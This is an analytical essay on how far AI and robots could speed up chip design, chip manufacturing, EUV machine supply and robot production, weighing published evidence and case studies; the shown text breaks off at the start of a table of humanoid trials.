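It is hard to work out how much time AI saved. OpenAI went from first design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is a record for such an advanced chip. Richard Ho, its head of hardware, put the old norm at 18 months to two years in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, which would make AI-assisted design two to nearly three times as fast. But the nine months begin with the first RTL code, and the whole project took just under 20 months from the initial architecture to the first chip, according to Infobae. If Ho's norm includes architecture, most of the speed-up disappears. The dates also don't fit together well. Slides from the chip-design conference Hot Chips, covered by ServeTheHome (2026), put tape-out in late 2025, but Ho told Tom's Hardware that the work with AI started in November 2025 and continued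 until tape-out.

There are other reasons for caution. The team avoided difficult features such as stacking chips on top of each other, and Ho didn't promise nine months for the next design. A revised version of Jalapeño got up to 25% more performance per watt than the original, which may mean the first design had flaws. The engineers also used standard tools from companies like Synopsys and Cadence for the final checks before tape-out, because they wanted to be sure of the results. On the other hand, the team averaged fewer than 100 people, compared with the hundreds that Verkor considers normal, and it had no earlier chip to start from. A roughly twofold speed-up in coding and verification seems reasonable, but one project can't establish it.

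AI also helped write software for the chips after they were made. Writing fast programs for a new chip is difficult, and slow software can waste most of what the hardware can do. In one test, OpenAI's models raised the speed of an attention routine, a central part of a language model, from 0.31% of the chip's theoretical limit to 88.94% in about 40 hours. The starting point was very poor, so the ratio means little. A comparison with experts is more useful. For selected parts of one model, AI-written routines ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those OpenAI's specialists had already written.

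The models have since worked on another company's chip, AMD's flagship GPU. OpenAI reported improvements of up to 14% in the power, speed and area of the GPU's circuits over designs AMD had already optimised. It described this as about a year of progress in less than five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacturing, so measurements on real chips should follow. OpenAI wants to sell this kind of service, which is a reason to be careful with its "year of progress" claim, but AMD is unlikely to have sent worse circuits for manufacturing just to help a partner's marketing.

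Newer models are also better at this work. OpenAI gave successive models two small open-source processors and asked them to increase the number of instructions each could run per second. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* reports that a design scored zero if it failed to work or used more than 16 times the original area, and the best design scored 1. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score and the lowest cost. The models did better when they redesigned a processor from its specification than when they edited the existing code. This gives some support to premise 1, because it suggests that the models understand more than small local fixes, but these processors are far simpler than a GPU.

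### How far faster design can go

Mirhoseini and Goldie now run Ricursive Intelligence, a startup that aims to have AI design chips that train better AI. Ricursive Intelligence (2026) announced in January that it had raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion. It had no public benchmarks or products at that point, according to CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips*. The company focuses on the steps after verification, from converting code into logic gates to the final checks, according to Elektroniktidningen's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign*.

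Engineers normally divide a chip into dozens of blocks and lay out each one separately. Ricursive lays out the whole chip at once, which lets its software find arrangements that cross the boundaries between blocks. Goldie imagines designing a chip in a week, which would make custom chips affordable for uses too small to justify one today. But in October 2026 the founders had still only promised to share details of their unusual layouts later, according to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026). In November the company released Ripple-65B, a general version of the language model behind its platform. The model's scores in DonanımHaber's *Google'ın eski çip mimarları, sıfırdan çip tasarlayabilen yapay zekâ geliştirdi* are for programming tasks, so they are weak evidence of how good the company's chips are.

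Even if Ricursive succeeds and design takes almost no time, a fab still has to make the chip. If design takes 18 months and the first chips need four more months in the fab, instant design would cut the wait from 22 months to four. That is 5.5 times as fast, which is the most that speeding up design alone could achieve. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Verkor's team gives it as the reason for automating every step of design.

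The pace of manufacturing progress also limits how much faster design can help. Ho doubts that OpenAI will do nine-month projects back to back, because manufacturing technology won't have advanced enough in between, and replacing a fleet of chips for a 2% gain isn't worth the trouble. Faster design would still let developers try more architectures and fit chips more closely to new models. But a large part of the progress in chips has come from smaller transistors, better memory and better packaging, which require experiments.

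### Experiments, tacit knowledge and scarce data

A modern chip goes through hundreds of manufacturing steps, and each has a recipe. For plasma etching, which cuts tiny holes and trenches with charged gas, engineers choose the gases, pressure, temperature, voltages and time. A change that improves one hole may ruin the holes near the wafer's edge or cause problems 50 steps later. A wafer can spend around three months in the fab before anyone can test a finished chip.

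A program that develops transistors can't get the thousands of automatic scores a day that a program designing circuits can learn from. Another problem is *tacit knowledge*, which, as Forethought noted, passes from master to apprentice. An example is knowing from the look of a defect which valve has probably started to leak. Chipmakers and their suppliers keep most of their written records secret, and those records contain more about what worked than about the many things that didn't.

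Chip design provides some evidence for this too. Verkor's agent needed an explicit rule about clock cycles, and Google's chip engineers distrusted a measure that came from research papers. Clive Chan, one of Jalapeño's main engineers, left OpenAI in June 2026 for Anthropic's hardware team. Anthropic confirmed in August that it wanted to design its own chips, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Even companies with the best models apparently still find experienced people worth competing for.

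In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Keren Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, a maker of etching machines, tested the value of experience. They built a simulated etching process and asked people and algorithms to find a recipe that met a set of targets. Each trial had a price, and the goal was to reach the targets at the lowest total cost. The best human, a senior engineer, spent $105,000. The algorithms started with no knowledge of etching and rarely beat that, because they wasted money on hopeless recipes. They were much better than people at the final fine adjustments. When the engineer did the early work and an algorithm took over, the cost fell to about $52,000.

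The experiment probably understates what AI can do at the start, because a current language model can read a textbook on plasma physics and the 2023 algorithms couldn't. But the expert's advantage also came from years of work on real machines, and it isn't clear how much of what the expert learned there is in textbooks. The result supports both sides, since experience was valuable and choosing trials better halved the cost.

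### Self-driving laboratories

A *self-driving laboratory* combines this way of choosing trials with robots that carry them out. A person sets a goal, such as a cheaper catalyst. Software proposes a recipe, robots mix and heat the ingredients, and instruments measure the result. The software then updates its predictions and proposes the next recipe, and the cycle can continue day and night.

Many of these laboratories choose trials by Bayesian optimisation. The software uses the results so far to estimate a score *μ* for each untried recipe, along with an uncertainty *σ*. A simple rule is to try the recipe with the highest *μ* + *kσ*, where *k* sets how much weight uncertainty gets. Suppose recipe A has an expected score of 80 with an uncertainty of 2, and recipe B has 75 with an uncertainty of 10. With *k* = 1, A gets 82 and B gets 85, so the robots try B. B will probably turn out worse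 than A, but it could be much better, and testing it will improve the software's estimates more.

This works well with a few ingredients but badly with 20, because the number of possible mixtures becomes enormous. CRESt, a system that Ju Li's group at MIT described in *Nature* in 2025, uses language models to address this. Before any experiment, it represents each recipe as a list of numbers based on published research about the ingredients. It then reduces these numbers to the few combinations that account for most of the differences in performance, and runs Bayesian optimisation on those. New measurements and researchers' comments go back into the model.

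Li's group used CRESt to look for a catalyst for a fuel cell that runs on formate salt. Such cells normally need a lot of palladium, which is expensive. A robot mixed the liquids, another machine rapidly heated the samples to form catalysts, and an automated station tested them. In three months, the system explored more than 900 chemical compositions and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests. The best catalyst combined eight elements and delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. In a working fuel cell, it produced a record power density with a quarter of the precious metal used in earlier devices.

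The laboratory also had trouble getting the same result twice, because a sample might be a millimetre out of shape or a pipette might have moved something. The group added cameras and a model to interpret the images and suggest what had gone wrong, which made the results more consistent. People still did most of the troubleshooting, and the group described CRESt as an assistant to researchers.

Measuring a result correctly can be just as hard. In 2023 researchers at Berkeley reported that a robot laboratory had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues re-examined the data in 2024 and concluded that none of the compounds was new. The automatic analysis had misidentified disordered versions of known materials as new ones. An AI that learned from such measurements would reach wrong conclusions, and faster robots would only produce more wrong measurements.

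### Can simulation replace trials?

The reply to the objection is that AI needs fewer trials than people do. It can simulate a million candidate materials and send only the best hundred to the laboratory. It can also read every relevant paper and plan each experiment to rule out as many possibilities as it can. Even failed trials become useful when a machine records all of them. Tacit knowledge could also become less scarce if companies share data or let AI watch their experts at work. OpenAI's projects with AMD and Synopsys are an early version of this, and Nvidia has trained language models on its own internal engineering documents since 2023.

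This reply is stronger for some subjects than for others. Physicists can very accurately simulate light reflecting off mirrors or heat flowing through a chip package. Simulations of a plasma etching a stack of new materials are much less reliable, and engineers have to correct them with measurements from the machine that will do the etching. In such cases, simulation reduces the number of trials but can't eliminate them, and old measurements help less the more unusual the new process is.

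Development time depends as much on how many trials must run one after another as on the total number. If a process needs 20 rounds of full wafers, each taking three months, development takes five years. An AI that chose experiments well enough to halve the number of rounds would cut this to two and a half years. Running 100 experiments in each round would save more time, but only if the next round doesn't depend on a single result from the last one. Fabs already save time with short tests that cover only a few steps and take days, and an AI could make better use of these. But some problems show up only in a finished chip, or after it has run for months.

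Chipmaking equipment is harder still. ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with EUV in 2019. Much of the delay came from making the light source bright and reliable enough, which required building machines, running them and finding out what broke. An AI could have suggested better tin droplets for the light source much sooner, but testing them would still have required a vacuum chamber, a powerful laser and a way to clean tin off the mirror.

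Premise 1 can still be true, since even a modest reduction in the number of trials would speed up hardware research. But a thousand times as much AI thinking won't produce a thousand times as much progress while the number of laboratories stays the same. Eventually, the best way to speed up the research is to build more experimental equipment. The richest source of experimental data is the production line, where every wafer shows how well a recipe worked, and the companies that run the fabs own those data.

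## Automating chip factories

In normal production, a leading fab already runs with very little human labour. Machines move and schedule the wafers, adjust the recipes and look for defects. People still repair the machines, install new ones, work out why chips fail and construct the buildings. Premise 2 depends on how much of this remaining work AI and robots could take over, and whether chip output would grow faster if they did.

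### What machines already do

Wafers travel in sealed pods that hold up to 25 each. Small vehicles on ceiling rails pick up a pod, carry it to the next machine and lower it on a hoist. Chipmakers adopted this system around 2000, when they moved to 30-centimetre wafers, because a full pod weighs about 9 kilograms and people carrying one might drop it. Making a modern chip takes more than 1,000 steps, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025). A fab that processes 100,000 wafers a month fills 4,000 pods, so if each step took a separate trip, the vehicles would make about 5,500 trips an hour.

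Dispatching software decides where each pod of wafers goes next. This is hard because wafers return to the same kinds of machine dozens of times, so new wafers compete with nearly finished ones. Some wafers also have to reach the next machine within hours, for example because bare silicon starts to oxidise after certain cleaning steps.

Queueing theory gives a rough idea of how much a better scheduler could add. By Kingman's formula, the average wait at a machine is about

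*W* = *V* × *t* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *t* is the time one job takes, *u* is the share of time the machine is busy, and *V* measures how irregular the arrivals and processing times are. If *V* is 1 and the machine is busy 90% of the time, each job waits nine times as long as it takes to process. If an AI halved *V* by smoothing the traffic and preventing breakdowns, the machine could be busy 94.7% of the time with the same wait. Output would rise by about 5%, which is worth a lot of money to TSMC but is far from a doubling.

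Process control software makes small corrections from one wafer to the next. Suppose an etching machine removes 2 nanometres a second and the last wafer's trench came out 2 nanometres too deep. Some of that error is random, so the software might correct for half of it and etch the next wafer for half a second less. Measuring every wafer would take too long, so some fabs estimate the result from the machine's own sensors. SK Hynix reported in 2023 that estimation software from its affiliate Gauss Labs had reduced variation in its film deposition by about a fifth.

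Inspection machines photograph neighbouring chips on a wafer, which should look identical, and flag any differences. An electron microscope examines a sample of the flagged spots more closely, and a neural network sorts them into categories such as scratches, particles and broken lines. Engineers mostly see the defects that the software can't classify.

### What people still do

Plasma slowly wears away the inside of an etching machine. Technicians must stop the machine, flush out toxic gas, open the chamber, replace the worn parts, clean the rest, reseal the chamber so that it holds a vacuum, and run test wafers. In December 2024 Lam Research announced Dextro, a robot arm on a cart that does some of these jobs while a technician supervises. Lam reported that Dextro fits certain parts more than twice as accurately as people do by hand. Dextro started with a few of Lam's own etching machines,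 while a large fab has around 2,000 machines of many kinds.

Even perfect maintenance by robots would increase output only modestly. ASML's newest EUV machines, called High-NA, are available for work nearly 90% of the time, according to Tom's Hardware. Raising that to 100% would yield at most 11% more wafers.

Raising *yield*, the share of chips on a wafer that work, could help more. In the simplest model, fatal defects fall at random, and yield is e^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the chip's area. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a phone chip of 1 square centimetre has a yield of 90%, but a large AI chip of 8 square centimetres has a yield of only 45%. Halving the defects would raise the AI chip's yield to 67%, giving about 50% more good chips from the same machines. In practice, the gain is smaller because designers include spare circuits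 so that a chip with a defect can still be sold.

To find the source of defects, an engineer may have to trace a pattern of failures near the wafer's edge to a worn seal in a machine used 400 steps earlier. AI should be good at this, since the fab records nearly everything and the answer is often in the data. But confirming the answer can still require opening the machine or running more wafers. The gains are also limited, because yield can't go above 100%.

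Installing machines takes even more manual work than maintaining them. Semiconductor Digest reports an example from Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, a company that has helped build close to 300 fabs. A fab with 2,000 machines and an average of 50 pipes, cables and other connections per machine has 100,000 connections in total. The first High-NA machines arrived in about 250 crates, and ASML expected installation to take 250 engineers six months. Robots have done much less of this work than of moving pods, because sites differ slightly and crews do each job only once.

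### Few workers and little to save

TSMC said in 2024 that its first three Arizona fabs would cost more than $65 billion and employ about 6,000 people. That is nearly $11 million of investment per job. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights estimated in 2025 that labour accounts for less than 2% of the cost of processing a wafer at TSMC, while equipment accounts for well over two-thirds.

These figures leave out many of the people a chipmaker needs. TSMC had about 84,000 employees at the end of 2024, including researchers, managers and the engineers who get new manufacturing processes running, but not counting anyone at ASML or its other suppliers. TSMC employees' pay and bonuses came to roughly a tenth of its revenue, so even if AI replaced all of them at no cost, its chips would become only about 10% cheaper.

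Besides cost, a shortage of workers is a reason to automate. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, forecast in 2023 that the US industry would create 115,000 jobs by 2030 and fail to fill 67,000 of them. About two-fifths of the unfilled jobs would be for technicians. If a shortage of technicians delays a new fab, robots that can do their work are worth much more than the technicians' wages.

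### What chipmakers have tried

Companies announce many AI projects in fabs but publish few results. Some of the best numbers date from 2021, when the World Economic Forum credited a system of sensors and automatic fault diagnosis at Micron's memory fab in Taichung, Taiwan, with a 20% faster ramp-up of new products, 30% less unplanned downtime and 20% higher labour productivity. Micron supplied the data, and the fab probably improved for other reasons too.

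Samsung announced in October 2025 that it would build an "AI factory" with more than 50,000 Nvidia chips to connect design, production and quality control. It had already used Nvidia's software to make computational lithography 20 times as fast. This calculation distorts the pattern on a mask so that light prints the right shape on the wafer. The speedup helps Samsung get a new chip into production sooner, but it doesn't make the lithography machines print more wafers per hour. The rest of the project was still a plan. Korean media had also reported that Samsung wanted fabs without human workers by 2030.

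SK Group, which owns SK Hynix, announced a project of similar size with Nvidia on the same day. SK Hynix planned to build a *digital twin* of its fabs, a detailed simulation in which engineers can test changes before making them on the production line. TSMC has used similar Nvidia software to plan the layout of new fabs, including their pipes. This could matter more for growth than most of the other projects because it affects how quickly TSMC can build fabs, but neither company has published how many months it saves.

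These results support a weak form of premise 2. AI already does much of the cognitive work in day-to-day production, and the robots for the physical work are improving. But no leading-edge fab is publicly known to have maintained itself, even for a month.

### From groundbreaking to full output

A fab with no operators takes as long to build as any other. Blaschitz estimated that construction takes 30–40 million hours of work, 83,000 tons of reinforcing steel and 5,600 miles of cable. Finishing in 20 months would require an average of about 9,000–12,000 workers, each working 2,000 hours a year, which is several times as many as the finished fab employs. Robots that could do construction work would therefore speed up growth more than robots that could run the fab.

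Building times vary a lot by country. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* gives an average of 19 months for Taiwan. The United States takes twice as long, partly because of permits and because crews there don't work around the clock, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Blaschitz emphasised experience, and said that Taiwanese construction drawings leave out half the details that Western builders need. TSMC's first Arizona fab took nearly five years, which Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US* attributes to labour problems, soaring costs and cultural barriers. TSMC expects later fabs to take about two years, now that it has found reliable contractors.

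| Fab | Time | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, average | 19 months | Permits and design to handover of the building | Exyte |
| Europe | 34 months | Permits and design to first wafers | Semiconductor Digest |
| United States | 38 months | Permits and design to first wafers | Semiconductor Digest |
| TSMC's first in Arizona | Nearly 5 years | Groundbreaking to production | Tom's Hardware |

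On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chairman, C.C. Wei, said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. He was answering an analyst's question about Terafab, the planned Tesla and SpaceX fab, and said there were "no shortcuts". Wei has an interest in making a competitor's project look slow, but TSMC's own schedule fits his numbers. Its second Arizona building was complete by April 2026. Workers were still moving in machines that October, and production should start in the third quarter of 2027, according to UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026).

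During the ramp-up, engineers match each new machine to its counterparts elsewhere, run test wafers through the whole process, find out what is wrong and try again. Each full pass takes months. TSMC began high-volume production of 2 nm chips at the end of 2025, and these accounted for only 3% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The company expects its capacity for this family of chips to more than double in 2027, which is fast, though a new process starts with almost no capacity.

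Wei gave a longer figure of five to seven years on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). It covers developing a new process as well as building and ramping up the fabs. A production chain that only needed to make more of itself could skip the development and copy a working fab. Intel has long done something similar under the name "Copy Exactly", reproducing a successful fab down to details such as the pumps and pipes. The relevant time for a chain that copies itself is therefore the three to five years for construction and ramp-up.

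Robots could shorten this, though by less than you might expect from the hours they can work. Suppose a building takes 19 months and qualifying the production lines takes another 12. If construction robots halved the building time, the total would fall from 31 months to 21.5, so the fab would be ready 1.4 times as fast. To do much better, AI would also have to shorten qualification, either by getting the process right in fewer passes or by making each pass shorter.

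Chipmakers can increase output somewhat without building new fabs. TSMC is converting 5 nm machines to make 3 nm chips and moving work between generations of equipment. ASML sells upgrades that make installed lithography machines faster. These measures take much less time than building a fab, but they can't keep doubling output.

TSMC also deliberately limits its own expansion. It raised its 2026 investment budget to $60–64 billion, compared with $101 billion over the previous three years combined. It is building 13 advanced and packaging fabs in Taiwan and has promised another $100 billion for Arizona. But Wei said that he believes each customer's forecast but not the total, because all of them expect to win. TSMC checks how customers' data centres are progressing so that its chips won't sit in storage. An owner certain of needing every chip could build more aggressively, so today's pace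 is not a physical maximum.

### The supply of EUV machines

New fabs for leading-edge chips need EUV machines from ASML. ASML (2026) announced in July that it planned to raise capacity by 30% for 2027 but was only investigating a further 30% for 2028. It expects to fall short of demand even if it manages both.

TSMC said in July that it saw no bottlenecks to its expansion, which seems to contradict this, but both companies are probably right. TSMC plans years ahead with its suppliers and has ordered what its plan requires, so the shortage mostly affects anyone who wants to expand faster than planned.

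ASML is trying to increase output by testing each machine less before delivery, converting clean-room space from research to production, and helping suppliers remove bottlenecks, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. A faster model, due in early 2027, will process up to 260 wafers an hour, compared with 230 for the current one.

By a rough calculation, these plans would increase total EUV capacity 2.3-fold in three years, a doubling time of about two and a half years. ASML had delivered about 300 EUV machines by the end of 2025. If they average 170 wafers an hour each, together they can process about 51,000. Over the next three years, ASML would add 260 machines (65, then 85, then 110), which at the newer models' speeds could process about 66,000 more wafers an hour. The number of finished chips would grow more slowly if newer processes needed more EUV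 steps per wafer.

Customers spend most of their wait in a queue, because building a machine takes only months. More assembly staff and space would shorten the queue, and robots could provide some of that labour. But ASML also needs more mirrors from Zeiss and more lasers from TRUMPF, whose production depends on its own specialised equipment. The delays add up if each supplier waits for firm orders before expanding. Even if they all expand at once, ASML can increase output only as fast as its slowest supplier allows.

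### Would chips hold back an annual doubling?

If machines did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made, physical output might double in about a year (the section "How fast a closed production chain could double" explains the calculation). Some critics think a shortage of leading-edge chips would prevent this. Every robot and every AI worker needs chips, fabs take years to build, and ASML has not yet doubled its output in a year, despite the money on offer. Even if the first doubling were possible, chips might run short by the third or fourth.

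The main reply is that chips are a small part of the capital such an economy would need. The world invests roughly $30 trillion a year in buildings, machines and infrastructure, and TSMC's budget is about 0.2% of that. If chips were a high priority, the economy could spend ten times as much on fabs without giving up much else, and could make up for long building times by starting more fabs earlier.

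Suppose chip output has to double every year and each fab takes three years to build and ramp up. Builders then have to prepare for demand eight times today's, which means seven new fabs in progress for every one in operation. If they spread the spending evenly over the three years, the money tied up in unfinished fabs would be about 2.4 times the value of the working ones. If working fabs made up 2% of all capital, unfinished ones would add nearly 5%. That would slow growth somewhat but not stop it.

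This reply is convincing for an economy that has already been growing fast for several years. It is much weaker when fast growth begins, because nobody is building seven fabs for every one in operation today. If AI that could replace most workers arrived in 2028, the fabs that opened in 2029 and 2030 would be ones started years earlier, with machines that ASML had already agreed to deliver. More spending in 2028 would mostly bring more chips in the early 2030s. So chips could limit growth for several years, even if they don't limit it in the long run.

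In the meantime, the big AI chip designers could take wafers from the makers of phones and PCs. They used 12% of advanced logic output in 2025, so they could in principle double their share three times, to 96%, without any new fabs. High-bandwidth memory already goes almost entirely into AI chips, so getting more of it without new fabs would require memory makers to convert lines that now make ordinary memory. TSMC's packaging capacity, by contrast, doubled roughly every 11 months in 2024 and 2025. Packaging needs less specialized equipment than lithography, so its fast growth suggests that the long delays are specific to certain machines.

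The economy could also use older chips. TSMC made Nvidia's 2020 A100 on a 7 nm process without EUV. An H100 does about three times as many operations per second and almost twice as many per watt, partly because of better design. Using older processes would therefore require more chips, more memory and larger power plants for the same work, but it would avoid the wait for EUV machines. ASML expects to make about 130 of its most advanced DUV machines in 2026, twice as many as its EUV machines. Many of the chips in robots, such as those that control motors, don't need a leading-edge process at all.

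Much of the disagreement is about how much computing power an AI needs to replace a worker. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged that 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of one H100 chip, were more likely than not enough to match the human brain, given the right software. Since an H100 can run day and night, it could then do the work of about four full-time employees. At the New Carlisle data centre's cost of $50,000 per H100-equivalent, that is $12,500 per worker, much less than the roughly $200,000 of buildings and equipment that American businesses own per worker. But Carlsmith thought the requirement could easily be 100 times higher or lower. If it were 100 times higher, computing hardware would cost $1.25 million per worker, and chips would make up most of the economy's capital.

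Developers could narrow this range by publishing how much computing power their models use to do a full job, including failed attempts. ASML's deliveries of EUV machines in 2027 and 2028 will also be informative, because customers are now willing to pay almost anything for more of them. If ASML delivers well over 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, supply responds to money faster than the critics expect. If it falls short despite full order books, money alone can't speed up supply much, and the case for an annual doubling would depend on AI finding a faster way to make the machines or a way to do without them.

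## Robots that make robots and components

Chip factories are among the most automated parts of the production chain. In much of the rest, people still wire up machines, load trucks and plug cables into servers, and premise 2 requires machines to do those jobs too. Specialised machines work well when identical parts arrive in the same position every time. For other tasks, the argument relies on general-purpose robots, which factories would first have to make in large numbers.

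### How many robots ordinary factories could make

In a study for Epoch AI, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) asked how quickly robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They started from output in 2025 and its trend since 2022.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
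| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The humanoid trend is the least reliable, because the industry started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. The trend has roughly held so far. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports a forecast that Chinese humanoid shipments will rise from about 18,000 in 2025 to 62,500 in 2026, which implies a doubling time of just under seven months.

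Denain and Rivière then looked at how sudden demand had affected output growth in other industries. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year after it. Growth in tank output rose from 2.57-fold to 4.47-fold a year in the United States and from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold in the Soviet Union. The yearly multiples therefore increased by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 2.2. Quadruped robot output now grows about 2.3-fold a year, so a similar shock would raise that to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold, doubling output every five to seven months.

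Two of their cases fall well outside this range. The war in Ukraine accelerated production of small piloted drones by only about 1.2 times. American synthetic rubber production went from no growth to growing 4.65-fold a year, though the industry still took four years to build. It's also unclear why robot production should accelerate by the same ratio as tank production. Useful robots might attract far more money than any of these products did, but a government at war can order a car company to switch to other products.

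A new robot factory can take months to build, while a chip fab takes years. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière consider six to nine months realistic in China if cost is not a constraint, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. Western companies can instead convert car plants in six to ten months. Tesla has since converted a car line in Fremont, California. The last Model S and Model X cars left the line in early May 2026, and by October 21 the company had started making its Optimus humanoid there, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026).

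Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Around 40,000 people could build the factories and another 40,000–120,000 could run them. The estimate assumes that each square foot of factory yields 0.09 humanoids a year, a discounted version of one American plant's target. UBTech opened a newer plant in Liuzhou, China, in September 2026, with 14,000 square metres of space and a planned capacity of more than 10,000 robots a year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). That is a similar yield, about 0.07 per square foot. But both figures are based on planned output, and the American plant was making at most 500 robots a year.

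Precision reducers, a kind of gearbox, are the tightest limit on humanoid production. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, so a humanoid needs a reducer at each major joint to trade speed for force. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid uses six, so current output is enough for 500,000 humanoids. Cycloidal reducers set the same limit, at 2 million a year and four per robot. Current output of strain wave gears, which fit into wrists and fingers, would be enough for a million humanoids, torque sensors for 1.25 million and servo motors for about 4.5 million. Cameras, batteries and bearings are made in large enough numbers that they are far from limiting production.

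The ceiling of half a million humanoids a year is about 30 times the 2025 output, but it assumes that humanoids get every reducer in the world. Robotic arms also need reducers, and expanding a production chain would take more arms. Elon Musk's goal for Tesla is 20,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). That is about a million a year, twice the ceiling for the whole industry, though the exact ceiling depends on the mix of parts in each design. Optimus also has about 50 actuators (a motor with its gearing) in each hand. If other companies copied this, the number of reducers per robot could triple.

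Reducer makers can expand much more easily than chipmakers, because their gears need only micrometre precision and no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think a demand shock could raise it 10- to 30-fold.

If the shock comes at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think 1.5–3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5–10 million is plausible, while more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Their wartime comparison alone suggested 10–30 million, but much of 2028 would go into building factories. Their central estimate for quadrupeds is 8–15 million a year, and they call 300–500 million drones a year ambitious but physically possible. Even the middle of the humanoid range would matter a great deal, because ten million humanoids working around the clock at human speed would supply as many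 hours as about 40 million full-time employees.

The study leaves out robots that build robots and assumes that ordinary managers and workers run everything. Its ranges are therefore best read as the speed of the first few waves, before the new robots start to help.

### Factories without workers

Robots have been building robots for 25 years. FANUC, a Japanese maker of robotic arms, began unattended assembly at its site near Mount Fuji in 2001. According to press reports from 2003, the line made about 50 robots a day and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. Yet the world's output of robotic arms still takes eight years to double. FANUC makes only as many arms as it can sell, and engineers have to program and install each one for a particular job. FANUC has automated assembly very thoroughly, but its closure is low. It buys precision reducers, for example, from another company, Nabtesco.

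Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and cars, opened a phone factory in Beijing in 2024. The company says the factory can make 10 million phones a year and run around the clock without production workers. This is possible because the phones are nearly identical, which makes it worthwhile to build a special machine for each step. People still maintain those machines, and suppliers send in the chips, screens and batteries.

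Server assembly is harder to automate in this way because designs change every year or two and volumes are smaller. Machines place the components on circuit boards, but people do much of the later work, such as fitting cooling plates and connecting cables that bend unpredictably. Reuters reported in June 2025 that Foxconn and Nvidia were discussing using humanoids in a new server factory in Houston, and that Foxconn had been training robots to pick up objects and insert cables. Redesigning servers may remove more human labour from assembly than better robot hands would. Nvidia says the cable-free trays in its Rubin systems are up to 18 times as fast to assemble and service as the Blackwell ones.

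### Humanoids at work in 2026

Most humanoid robots in factories are still in trials. The nearest thing to routine work is at ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, where 15 Kuavo robots from Leju Robotics load and move parts. City News Service reports that they worked around 1,000 hours and handled more than 60,000 parts in a year. At the robots' usual speed, 60,000 parts take about 625 hours, so the 1,000 hours are presumably the total for all 15 robots, or less than 70 hours each. One skilled person could have loaded all the parts in about 250 hours, or six weeks of full-time work.

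The best published success rate comes from a seller's press release. AGIBOT (2026), a Chinese robot maker, announced in April that its G2 robots were loading tablets into test stations at Longcheer, a contract manufacturer. The robots work alongside human staff in real production, but the figures cover only 140 hours, less than six days of continuous running. Tablets are also rigid and similar in shape, which makes them easier to handle than most things in a factory.

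Two humanoids from the American company Figure placed sheet metal parts on a welding fixture at BMW's South Carolina plant during an 11-month pilot (Assembly Magazine, 2025). Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that they loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours. At three parts per cycle, they averaged one cycle every 150 seconds, while the job required one every 84 seconds. Waiting for the rest of the line could explain the gap. Figure's targets were correct placement in more than 99% of cycles and no human interventions, but it did not publish the results. Its newer model, Figure 03, now sorts parts into the order in which the assembly line needs them. BMW is still validating this use and has announced no target for the number of robots, according to Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*.

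Xiaomi has shown the clearest improvement over time. In a three-hour test at its car factory, covered by Robotics and Automation News (2026) in March, its humanoids loaded nuts into a tightening fixture with a success rate of 90.2%. By July they were within one percentage point of human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). In November, Xiaomi released a video of two humanoids sorting flexible interior panels for a total of eight hours and five minutes. They stopped twice to recharge, and a third robot had to pick up a panel one of them had dropped, according to Innovation Post's *Xiaomi ci riesce*. Xiaomi hasn't said how long the stops lasted or whether people helped.

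Robots have done other jobs in shorter trials. Verdict's *Siemens trials Nvidia-powered humanoid robot for factory logistics* describes a wheeled robot carrying containers in a German electronics factory. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes robots from the company Aitu handling fabric for clothing makers.

| Robot and task | Stage | Speed | Success rate | Source |
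|---|---|---|---|---|
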